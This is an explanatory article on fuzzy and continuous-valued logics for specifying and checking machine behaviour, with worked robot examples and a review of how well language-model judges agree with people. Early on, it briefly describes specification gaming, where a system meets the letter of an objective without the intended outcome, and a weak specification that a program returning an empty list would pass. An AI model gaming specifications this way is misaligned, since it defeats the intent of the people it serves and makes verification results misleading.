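# Fuzzy and continuous-valued logics for specifying intended behaviour and checking it

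## Why intended behaviour might be specified in degrees

In fuzzy and continuous-valued logics, a statement can be partly true. Classical logic, which engineers usually call Boolean, has two truth values, true and false. A fuzzy logic has a range of values, normally the numbers from 0 to 1, and rules for computing the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. Logicians developed the earliest of these systems for their own sake, and people later used them to represent vague words such as "tall" and "huge". A more practical use is to specify what a machine should do in a form that a computer can compare with what the machine did.

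A specification is a written statement of how a system should behave. Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicine to the wards, and the staff want it to deliver promptly and keep a comfortable distance from people. A new porter could easily follow that instruction, but a computer can't evaluate it because neither "promptly" nor "comfortable" comes with a number. Someone has to supply the numbers, either as cut-offs (ten minutes, one metre) or as a scale from fully satisfactory to completely unsatisfactory.

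### Intent, specification and behaviour

The intent is what the staff want, the specification is the formula that an engineer writes down, and the behaviour is what the robot does in the corridor. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a Georgetown University research centre, makes nearly the same distinction for machine learning, between the task that a designer wants, the proxy objective that the designer specifies, and what the system ends up doing. The specification can fail to capture the intent, which validation checks for, and the behaviour can fail to meet the specification, which verification checks for.

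*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers such as 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The request could mean keeping one copy of each number, which returns 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which returns 1, 3, 4. A typical language model uses the first reading without clarifying the request. A formal condition on the output removes the ambiguity, and a test runner or theorem prover can then check the code against it. But no tool can establish that the user wanted that condition, because the intent is in the user's head.

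Expert review does not reliably close the validation gap either. Lahiri describes a specification, written by the language model GPT-4, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass verification. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies homework to get the right answers.

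*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to prove that an unmanned aircraft follows the Rules of the Air, a British regulation of some 15,000 words. The researchers translated a handful of the rules into logic and checked a mathematical model of the aircraft against them. The result is useful only if the formulas match the meaning of the rules and the model matches the aircraft, which the check does not establish. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) similarly describes the verification of computer chips as a relationship between two models, one of the chip and one of the designers' intentions. Degrees of truth do not remove this problem, because a graded formula can misstate what the ward staff want just as badly as a Boolean one.

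### What a yes-or-no specification does well

The Boolean version of the robot's instruction might be to deliver within 10 minutes and always stay at least 1 metre from every person. Temporal logics, which add operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, can express both requirements in one line. The instruction is then unambiguous, and anyone who disagrees with either limit can see exactly what it is.

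A true-or-false answer can also come with evidence that a score often lacks. In *From boolean to quantitative notions of correctness*, Henzinger (2010) writes that classical analysis preferably gives a proof when a property is true of a system and a counterexample when it is false. A counterexample is a particular run that breaks the rule, and an engineer can step through it to find the fault. Sogokon and colleagues note that software can do the whole comparison automatically for models with discrete states. They call this technique, model checking, a tremendous success, particularly for hardware.

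Boolean correctness also carries over from one description of a system to another. As Henzinger (2013) explains in *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification*, if an abstract model satisfies a requirement, and the code refines that model (adds detail without adding forbidden behaviour), then the code satisfies the requirement too. Engineers can therefore break a problem that is too large to check into smaller ones. Replacing "true" with a degree such as 0.8 requires a new version of this rule. Henzinger proposes using distances that obey the triangle inequality, so that the distance from the code to the requirement is at most the distance from the code to the model plus the distance from the model to the requirement.

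Many requirements have no meaningful degrees. For example, the requirement that a robot must not hand one patient's medicine to another is either met or broken.

### Where yes-or-no verdicts fall short

If the robot arrives at exactly 10 minutes it passes, and if it arrives one second later it fails, though nobody on the ward could tell the two deliveries apart. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) make the same objection about neural networks. Networks are commonly required to change their output by at most δ whenever the input changes by at most some small amount ε. Two networks that compute almost the same function can get opposite verdicts if the largest such output change is just below δ in one and just above it in the other, which Capucci and colleagues find unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry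 reports a general principle from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, called closeness, that statements of the same form about indistinguishable objects should stay close in respect of truth.

This complaint appeals to intuition, and it has limits because some sharp boundaries are real. A robot that touches a patient has done something different in kind from one that misses by a centimetre, and a statutory limit is sharp because the law makes it so. The complaint is strong for words like "promptly", where a sharp cutoff at ten minutes comes from the notation rather than from anything that happens on the ward.

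A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't show how bad a failure is. Fahrenberg (2022), in *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification*, uses a railway crossing whose gates must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. One model of the crossing guarantees the full 60 seconds, another guarantees 58, and in the third the train may arrive one second after the gates close. A Boolean model checker rejects the last two without distinguishing them, although the 58-second crossing might be acceptable or easy to fix and the one-second crossing could kill someone. Fahrenberg replaces the verdict with a distance from the specification, which is 0, 2 and 59 for the three models.

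For a single run, an engineer can read the size of the violation off the counterexample. This is harder when a program must search through thousands of candidate behaviours for a better one, because a result of "false" doesn't show which failing candidates are closer to meeting the specification. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue that Boolean semantics suits motion planning poorly for this reason, because the optimiser often needs a quantity to improve.

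Engineers have been writing crude grades into requirements for years. Among the spacecraft requirements that Sogokon and colleagues collect, one calls for a pointing accuracy below 1 degree as a threshold and below 0.08 degrees as an objective. These are two Boolean rules, one stricter than the other. More cut-offs would give a finer scale, but *Discounting in LTL* (2014) objects, in the case of deadlines in temporal logic, that any such scheme divides the future into finitely many zones. A small difference at the boundary between zones can still change the grade abruptly.

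Requirements can also conflict, and a true-or-false specification does not rank the options when each of them breaks a requirement. Halder and colleagues give the example of a car behind a broken-down vehicle that it cannot pass without crossing the lane boundary, so the rule to stay in lane conflicts with the aim of making progress. In their ranking of possible paths, the best one leaves the lane, passes the vehicle and comes back, while the worst breaks the rule against collisions. A single formula that joins all the rules with "and" is false for both. The hospital robot has the same problem in a corridor full of visitors if it can either squeeze past at 0.8 metres or wait and arrive after 12 minutes. Both options violate the specification, so they get the same result as hitting the visitors.

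*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes the usual approach to synthesis as looking for a strategy that satisfies the specification and reporting failure when none exists. That is not much help to a car already in traffic. The writer of the specification could list every exception in advance, but Halder and colleagues call that cumbersome and often intractable. Of the three complaints, though, this one gives degrees the least support, because priorities can resolve much of a conflict. The 2013 planner works with an ordered list of Boolean rules and gives up the less important ones first. Degrees then help to choose between two behaviours that break the same rule by different amounts.

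Henzinger argues more generally that people often prefer one of two correct programs because it copes better with faulty inputs, or one of two incorrect programs because it misbehaves less often or less severely. He was setting out the aims of a research project, so his argument is a reason to want a graded theory, not evidence that one works.

### What a degree of truth is

A degree of truth is a number that measures how far a statement holds. On the usual scale, 0 is totally false, 1 is totally true, and values in between are partly true. For the hospital robot, let "promptly" have degree 1 for any delivery of up to 5 minutes and fall linearly to 0 at 15 minutes, so that a delivery of t minutes between those points has degree (15 − t)/10. Let "a comfortable distance" have degree 0 when the robot's closest approach to a person is 0.5 metres or less and rise linearly to 1 at 1.5 metres, so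 that a closest approach of d metres between those points has degree d − 0.5. These definitions give the following degrees for two runs of the robot.

| | Delivery time | Degree of "promptly" | Closest approach | Degree of "comfortable distance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 7 minutes | 0.8 | 0.9 m | 0.4 |
| Run B | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 1.1 m | 0.6 |

Under the cut-offs of 10 minutes and 1 metre, Run A fails and Run B passes with nothing to spare. On the graded scale, delaying Run B by a second lowers its promptness from 0.5 to about 0.498, which roughly matches how little the delay matters. The scale also shows that A was faster than B but came rather close to someone, while B kept more distance. Which run was better depends on which version of "and" combines the two degrees, and the degrees depend on the two sloping lines (membership functions) that somebody chose.

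### Numbers that look like degrees of truth

People often confuse degrees of truth with probabilities, which also run from 0 to 1. Run A is known to have taken 7 minutes, and "the robot delivered promptly" is true of it to degree 0.8. Suppose instead that tomorrow's delivery has a probability of 0.8 of arriving within 10 minutes. Whether it will do so is a precise question with an unknown answer, which will be either yes or no by tomorrow evening. A manager who reads the first 0.8 as a probability will expect one delivery in five to miss the deadline, and Run A gives no grounds for that. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 2013) distinguishes fuzzy logic, which deals with vague propositions that can be more or less true, from probability, which deals with the degree of belief in propositions that are either true or false.

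Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. When a fair coin is tossed, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5, and "heads and tails" has probability 0. But "heads and heads" also joins two statements of probability 0.5, and its probability is 0.5. No rule can therefore compute the probability of an "and" from the probabilities of its parts alone. Degrees of truth permit such a rule, a property logicians call truth-functionality, and mainstream fuzzy logic builds it in. This lets a computer evaluate a long graded formula piece by piece. *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) reports a complaint by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, two specialists in uncertain reasoning, that researchers have traditionally confused degrees of belief with truth values.

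Hájek and colleagues connect probability to degrees of truth. They take a sharp statement, such as "the robot arrives within 10 minutes", and form a vague statement from it, "it is probable that the robot arrives within 10 minutes". If the sharp statement has probability 0.9, they let the vague one be true to degree 0.9. *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) still builds on this construction.

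A confidence is a number that a person or program attaches to its own judgement. The robot's vision software might label a shape ahead as a person with confidence 0.7. Cleaning the camera lens may raise that confidence to 0.95, but the shape is still 1.1 metres away, and the degree to which that is "a comfortable distance" is still 0.6.

A reward is a number that a designer assigns to behaviour so that a learning system will seek more of it. The designer might give a robot 10 points per delivery, or 1,000, but neither number measures how true a statement is. Rewards also add up, so thirty hurried deliveries can outscore ten careful ones. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* describes related work in which a planner maximises the total reward for a set of specifications, with each reward weighted by the probability of satisfying its specification. The reward represents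 how much a specification matters and the probability represents how likely the system is to satisfy it, but the specification itself is still either true or false.

In practice, the distinction between preference and partial truth is not always sharp. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) has an example in which a system grants access to its users. An immediate grant that lasts for only one transaction gets a satisfaction value of 2/3, and a delayed one gets 1/3. These values represent how satisfied the designer would be, rather than how well a vague word applies, so they are closer to preferences than to partial truth, but the same formulas process both.

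### A short history

Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published a many-valued logic in 1930, in which "not" turns a value x into 1 − x. In 1965, Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, to which an object can belong to a degree between 0 and 1, as a person might to the set of tall people. Fuzzy logic arose when Joseph Goguen and others applied these degrees to truth. Engineers used the name for a loose family of techniques in control and classification, while Petr Hájek's 1998 monograph established mathematical fuzzy logic as a stricter discipline, with axioms and completeness proofs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mathematicians also developed continuous logic, whose formulas take real values, which makes it suitable for studying structures with a built-in notion of distance. Capucci and colleagues place continuous logic in the same century-old tradition, and observe that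 in all these logics an inference is still either valid or invalid.

Computer scientists who verify programs adopted degrees later. Over two decades they had added clocks and probabilities to their models, but Henzinger complained in 2013 that their theories were still essentially Boolean, because they gave only a yes-or-no answer to whether a system met its deadline, or met it with a certain probability. Two developments in AI have since made the matter more pressing. First, neural networks learn by small numerical adjustments, so a specification that guides their training must yield a number that responds to small changes. Capucci and colleagues, several of them funded by the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, work on this problem. Second, autonomous machines now fall under rules that legislators wrote for people. Sogokon and colleagues cite drivers' duty to exercise "reasonable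 care", which the driver-assistance company Mobileye tried to define precisely in five rules, one of which forbids cutting in "recklessly".

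## Turning a word into a number

A membership function takes a measurement, such as the number of minutes a delivery took, and returns the degree to which a word applies to it. The two sloping lines for the hospital robot are membership functions of the simplest kind. For each line, the designer chooses the measurements at which the degree reaches 0 and 1. If the line for "promptly" had reached 0 at 12 minutes instead of 15, Run A's seven-minute delivery would have had degree 0.71 instead of 0.8.

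### Shapes and hedges

Some words can fail in two directions. A robot that leads a patient to the X-ray department can stay too close, but it can also get so far ahead that the patient loses sight of it. A trapezoidal function covers both cases with four corner points. The degree rises from 0 at x₁ to 1 at x₂, stays at 1 until x₃, and falls back to 0 at x₄:

μ(x) = max(min((x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁), 1, (x₄ − x)/(x₄ − x₃)), 0)

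If the corners are at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5 metres, a gap of 2 metres has degree 1 and a gap of 4 metres has degree 0.5. Designers who dislike the corners can use a smooth curve. One of Zadeh's curves for "young" equals 1 up to the age of 25 and 1/(1 + ((x − 25)/5)²) at any later age x, so a 30-year-old is young to degree 0.5 and a 35-year-old to degree 0.2. The curve looks more natural than a straight line, but someone still has to choose its parameters, here 25 and 5.

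Instructions also contain hedges, words such as "very" and "more or less" that strengthen or weaken another word. Zadeh's standard recipe squares the degree for "very" and takes its square root for "more or less". Run A, which is prompt to degree 0.8, is therefore very prompt to degree 0.64, and Run B drops from 0.5 to 0.25. But squaring leaves 1 unchanged, so a five-minute delivery is very prompt to degree 1, the same as a one-minute delivery. A nurse who asks for something "very promptly" may well mean faster than five minutes. In that case the designer has to shift the line towards shorter times instead of squaring the degrees. Only the nurse can settle which version matches the request.

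### Who draws the curve

The quickest method is for the designer to pick the corner points. Anyone can inspect the result, but it is one person's guess about what other people mean.

The designer could ask the patients instead. Suppose that 60 out of 100 patients accept a gap of 1.1 metres as comfortable, and 50 accept ten minutes as prompt. Those shares could serve as Run B's degrees, 0.6 and 0.5. The share of patients who accept both could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent, depending on how much the two groups overlap. As with probabilities, the two shares therefore do not fix the value of "comfortable and prompt" unless the designer assumes more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such assumption, in which every voter (here, a patient) has a fixed level of scepticism and judges all statements consistently with it. Every patient who accepts the harder statement then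 also accepts the easier one, so the share who accept both is the smaller of the two shares, 50 per cent. Real patients may not fit this assumption, since someone who is comfortable with a robot nearby may still be impatient for medicine.

Ratings carry more information than votes. Patients could rate several distances on a scale from 0 to 10, and the designer could divide the ratings by ten and fit the trapezoid that comes closest to them. But the fitted curve is an average. If half the patients are perfectly happy at 0.8 metres and the other half can't bear it, the curve gives 0.5 at that distance, which is wrong for all of them. People also use rating scales differently, so two patients who feel the same about a distance may rate it 7 and 9.

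### The curtain rule

A single rule can need several of these choices. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) work through a rule for a care robot, taken from earlier research on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. When a user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them unless the user is undressed, and even then it should open them if the user is highly distressed. Assadi and Inverardi rewrite this as a chain of conditions, testing first whether the user is dressed and, if not, whether the user is highly distressed. The terms "dressed" and "highly distressed" are still vague.

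For "dressed", Assadi and Inverardi imagine a user who gives each type of garment a number. A dress gets 1, sleepwear 0.8, bottoms such as trousers or a skirt 0.5, and tops 0.4. Socks, hats, belts and ties get 0.1, and jewellery gets 0. The user counts as dressed at 0.8 or above. Assadi and Inverardi call these numbers possibilities to distinguish them from probabilities. Cold weather raises the probability that someone is wearing socks without changing how much socks count towards being dressed.

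To combine the garments' values, they argue for taking the maximum, because putting on more pairs of socks does not make anyone more dressed. But by the maximum alone, a user in a T-shirt and trousers would score 0.5 and count as undressed. Their formula avoids this by taking the maximum within each kind of garment and adding the results across kinds, which gives 0.9. That seems sensible, although the sum is no longer a degree of truth because it can exceed 1 (a dress over a nightgown scores 1.8). Their algorithm differs from the formula, since they describe it as adding up the distinct values. If a user gave 0.45 to both tops and bottoms, the algorithm would count 0.45 only once, and she would count as undressed in a T-shirt and trousers. If she gave 0.45 to one and 0.46 to the other, she would count as dressed.

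In the worked example, the user is wearing only a sock and a hat. The sock scores 0.12 and the hat 0.11, and because their sum of 0.23 is below 0.8, the robot treats the user as undressed. This is obviously right, but almost any numbers would have produced the same result. A nightgown would have been a harder test. It scores exactly 0.8 and so counts as dressed, yet plenty of people would not want the curtains open while wearing one. The threshold also turns "dressed" into either 0 or 1, which discards the degrees.

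The distress score uses the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Membership functions turn each of these into degrees of three words, such as low, medium and high. Rules then connect the words, for example that an old person with high blood pressure, a high heart rate and a high temperature has high distress. Each rule has a weight w, which is the smallest of the four degrees in its "if" part, and an output D of 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. The score is the weighted average of the outputs:

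D\* = (sum of D × w) / (sum of w)

In the example the score is 0.635, and Assadi and Inverardi set the cut-off for high distress at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed. They don't show how they calculated 0.635, but the formula gives some reason to doubt the cut-off. If only rules with medium and high outputs apply, equal weights give a score of 0.65, so at 0.635 medium distress still slightly outweighs high. They also name a membership function for "highly" but never define it, and rely on the cut-off instead, so the word has no effect of its own. Squaring the score, as Zadeh does for "very", would give 0.40 and keep the curtains closed.

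They took the age curves from Zadeh and the heart-rate ranges from Harvard Health Publishing. They chose the garment degrees, both cut-offs and the three output values themselves. A number from a good source may still not fit the task. For a 40-year-old, they count 90 to 153 beats per minute as medium and anything above 180 as high. These are the usual target zone and maximum for exercise at that age, so a 40-year-old sitting in a chair with a pulse of 150 would count as medium.

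The robot's final action is still yes or no. It opens the curtains at a score of 0.61 and leaves them closed at 0.59, so the sudden jump that motivated the use of degrees remains, but at a different point. This is a little odd, since a robot could open curtains halfway. Assadi and Inverardi report no test with users, so their case study shows that a program can get from the rule to a decision, but not whether users would agree with that decision.

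### Ethical rules as a Petri net

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) goes further towards checking such rules. The paper's care robot brings medicine to a competent adult who refuses it, and the robot must choose whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. It rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, and trapezoidal functions convert each rating into the degree to which each of three words applies. The robot then uses fuzzy rules to infer the risk of physical harm and choose the corresponding action. Each rule also has a certainty factor, a number such as 0.8 that represents how strongly the experts believe the rule.

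Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a fuzzy Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram of circles, called places, and bars, called transitions. Here each place stands for a statement such as "risk is high" and each transition for a rule. When all the places leading into a transition hold a token, the transition fires and puts a token in the next place. In the fuzzy version, the tokens carry degrees, and each rule multiplies the smallest degree among its conditions by the rule's certainty factor and passes on the result.

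The verification method traces every state the net can reach to check for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. It finds none among the example's 12 rules. But it marks each statement as 1 or 0, so it would give the same result for any choice of membership functions. It also treats a severity that is both medium and high as a possible sign of inconsistency, although overlapping trapezoids are designed to allow this.

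The validation step compares the robot's rules with a reference model that the researchers discussed with domain experts. This comparison showed that the rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The researchers added the missing property and rule, then compared degrees in two test cases, where each degree had to exceed 0.70. In the first, severity is high to degree 0.9 and mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, so the risk is high to degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which passes.

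In the second case, the degree of "try again later" is 0.64, which fails. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still contains errors of meaning. By their own rule the figure should be about 0.51, since they multiply by only one of the two certainty factors. The case would still fail with the corrected figure, as it would with any input, because two successive certainty factors of 0.8 cap the result at 0.64 even when every condition is completely true. The failure comes from multiplying the truth of the conclusion by the degree of belief in the rules, so we can learn little from it about the patient or the robot. The useful finding came from simply comparing the considerations the experts had listed, which required no degrees.

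### Comparing degrees of different words

The curves have another problem when a specification combines two words. For the hospital robot, the ordinary mean and the product of the two degrees rank Run A first, while the minimum ranks Run B first.

Suppose a second designer ranks deliveries by promptness and distances by comfort as the first does, but draws both curves so that a degree of 0.4 becomes 0.1 and lower degrees shrink to stay below it. All the degrees stay in the same order. A third designer changes only the distance curve, so that 0.4 becomes 0.55 and 0.6 becomes 0.7.

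| | Run A | Run B | Mean (A, B) | Product (A, B) | Minimum (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curves | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| 0.4 becomes 0.1 on both scales | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.08, 0.30 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| Distance scale alone changes | 0.8 and 0.55 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.68, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.5 |

The second designer's curves reverse the rankings by mean and by product, so B now wins on both, but they don't change the ranking by minimum. The third designer's curve reverses the ranking by minimum as well, and it can be an ordinary straight line that starts at about 17 centimetres instead of 50 and still reaches 1 at 1.5 metres. The two robots did the same things in all three rows, so which run is "better" depends on where the designer thought discomfort becomes total.

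Each way of combining degrees assumes something different about them. The minimum assumes a shared order, so that comfort of degree 0.4 really is worse than promptness of degree 0.5. If that holds, the exact numbers don't matter. The logic built on the minimum is the only one of its family with this property, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls it a logic of comparative truth. The mean also requires comparable differences. Under the original curves, it ranks A above B because A leads by 0.3 on promptness and trails by only 0.2 on comfort, which makes sense only if a difference of 0.1 matters equally on both scales. The product compares ratios. A is 1.6 times as prompt as B, and B is 1.5 times as comfortable as A, but these ratios mean something only if 0 marks a real zero on each scale.

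Nothing in the meaning of "promptly" or "comfortable" guarantees any of this. A designer can try to establish it by asking the staff about trade-offs. If they say a certain distance would be as bad as a ten-minute delivery, the designer gives both the same degree. Asking how many extra minutes they would accept for another 20 centimetres can help make differences in degree comparable between the two words. But the answers describe the staff's preferences, so the degrees then partly measure preference as well as how well a word applies. The designer may want that for choosing between runs, as long as nobody presents the numbers as facts about the word "comfortable".

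### Language models as judges

Designers now often use a language model to assign degrees to words that no sensor measures, such as "helpful" for an answer or "coherent" for a summary. They write a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and the model, called a judge, applies it to the behaviour. The judge may answer yes or no to each criterion, in which case the degree is the share of criteria met. Or it may give a score from 1 to 5, which the designer rescales so that a 4 becomes 0.75. This rescaling is a membership function, and it assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is equal to the step from 1 to 2.

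Some designers instead take the number from the probabilities that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, they might treat 0.6 as a degree of truth. The original version of G-Eval, a judging method from 2023, similarly weights each possible score by its probability.

This confuses confidence with degree. A judge might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 because the robot stopped at a borderline distance, or because the log doesn't make the distance clear, and the number alone doesn't show which. Averaging the scores has the same flaw. A judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 averages 3, as does a judge that puts all its probability on 3, but only the second has rated the behaviour as middling. A token probability may still track human ratings of degree, but that has to be measured.

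### Do the judges agree with people?

Judges do fairly well on narrow yes-or-no criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched human annotation by two of the paper's own authors on 89.3 per cent of 664 criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts and the judge agreed on 79.4 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.59.

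Yes-or-no criteria can still depend on a judgement of degree. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares model judges with experts on 100 samples, each assessed by three experts. When the experts found that a criterion was not met, the judges agreed 89 to 98 per cent of the time, but the judges were stricter overall and rejected work that the experts accepted. The paper attributes this to different readings of partial fulfilment. An expert who passes a criterion that is 60 per cent met and a judge that requires 80 per cent could agree completely about the work and still give opposite verdicts. When choosing the better of two outputs overall, the best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, matched the majority of experts in 75.3 per cent of cases, with a kappa of only 0.44.

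People also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with them means little unless we know how well they agree among themselves. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, six people each labelled whether 30 replies violated a given criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) used correlations to compare five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

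| What the raters scored | Judge with person | Person with person |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply violates a criterion (*EUDAIMONIA*) | kappa 0.71 | kappa 0.76 |
| Task quality, with constraints that a rater can verify (Mukherjee and colleagues) | correlation 0.42 | correlation 0.47 |
| Hallucinations (Mukherjee and colleagues) | correlation 0.24 | correlation 0.36 |
| Linguistic acceptability (Mukherjee and colleagues) | correlation 0.21 | correlation 0.36 |

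The judges come close to the human level where a rater can check the answer, but fall to about 60 per cent of it on the two rubrics that Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective. The main reason to use degrees is to handle vague words, so the judges are weakest where a graded specification relies on them most. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a similar spread across tasks. Its judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the average of three human raters' scores for image generation, but only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms.

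Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the judges used a narrower range of scores than people did. On a second benchmark, about medical advice, the typical judge's scores were less than half as spread out as people's. That brings back the scale problem, because a criterion whose scores all fall near 0.6 has little influence on an average, whatever weight the designer meant it to have. Widening the spread is not enough. Training three of the models on human labels brought the spread up to the human level, but the correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

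These judges include some fairly old models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a panel of five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, mostly at low reasoning settings. On news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5, the panel's average had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.50 with the experts' average. Ignoring ties, this means the panel and the experts ordered about three-quarters of the pairs of summaries the same way. On the qualities of chat replies, the rank correlation was 0.73, calculated with a different formula.

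Han and Kim then tried to improve the rubrics without asking any people. They found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them more clearly. On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement, while editing the same number of other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. An editor with no human labels can't know which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts had in mind. Agreement among several judges on a degree is therefore weak evidence that people would choose the same one.

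In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that adding representative examples and extra context to a rubric increased agreement between people and models in essay scoring and instruction following. More complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement.

A judge can also make errors that disagreement about vague words doesn't explain. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a criterion requiring that a reply ask the user no follow-up questions. Given a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed and then marked the criterion as met. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found more generally that judges often fail to change their verdict when the criterion or the response is reversed. They could also partly predict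 the judges' scores from the rubric's text, without seeing the work being scored. The output of a membership function depends on the measurement, even though the function may be badly chosen.

### Do the judges agree with themselves?

If two instructions mean the same thing in different words, the degree should stay the same. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five models on 12 datasets. They gave each judge its original instruction and four rewordings, which human annotators had rated as describing much the same task. With one fixed wording and almost no randomness in the output, repeated runs had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement fell to an average of 0.40 according to the paper's table, or 0.24 according to its text. By either figure, the wording affected the judges far more than it affected ten people who worked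 from the same reworded instructions, whose agreement was 0.80.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a more careful comparison with 880 items and 25 judges. They gave each judge two wordings of the same instruction, and each wording twice, so that they could subtract the judge's disagreement with itself from its disagreement between wordings. (They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers and inflated the disagreement.) Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The reduction was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, roughly three times that of any other task. The other three tasks asked for a choice between two answers.

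The evidence is mixed on whether judges should stick to yes or no. Subasic and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts matched more often across wordings because there are fewer ways to differ. After correction for chance, they were slightly less consistent than graded scores. In the *JudgeSense* data, coherence remained the least stable task even after Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed its five scores into two. The vagueness of the word may matter more than the number of points on the scale. Subasic and colleagues saw the same pattern, with a kappa of 0.69 for whether an answer was grounded in its evidence and 0.26 for the general quality of a dialogue.

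Averaging over several wordings of the prompt makes the result more stable but requires more calls to the model, and a stable average can still be far from what people think. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) requires a judge's scores to stay stable under typos, line breaks and synonyms, but treats a fully reworded instruction as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. On that view, the exact prompt and model version belong in the specification, just as the corner points of a trapezoid do. An engineer who changes either one has redefined the word and should compare the judge's scores with human ratings again.

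## Combining requirements with "and", "or" and "if"

A specification usually combines several requirements. The hospital robot should deliver promptly *and* keep a comfortable distance, and *if* a person is near, it should slow down. Logicians call the operations that join such parts connectives. Boolean logic has only one "and", which is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. When truth comes in degrees, infinitely many versions of "and" agree with the Boolean one on 0 and 1. They include the minimum and the product, which ranked Runs A and B differently.

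### Three versions of "and"

Fuzzy logicians usually take their "and" from a family of operations called t-norms, which combine two numbers from 0 to 1 into a third. The order and grouping of the requirements don't matter, improving a requirement never lowers the result, and adding a fully satisfied requirement changes nothing. The three standard examples are the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz t-norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every other continuous t-norm can be built from pieces of these three. Each of the three has its own "or", "not" and "if". *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) sets these side by side.

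| | x and y | x or y | not x | if x then y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(x + y, 1) | 1 − x | min(1 − x + y, 1) |

The minimum scores a run by its worst part. The Łukasiewicz t-norm adds up the shortfalls and subtracts the total from 1, stopping at 0. Run A, which was prompt to degree 0.8 and comfortable to degree 0.4, falls short by 0.2 and 0.6, so it scores 0.2. Run B, with degrees 0.5 and 0.6, falls short by 0.5 and 0.4, so it scores 0.1. The product, which gave 0.32 and 0.30, is less severe.

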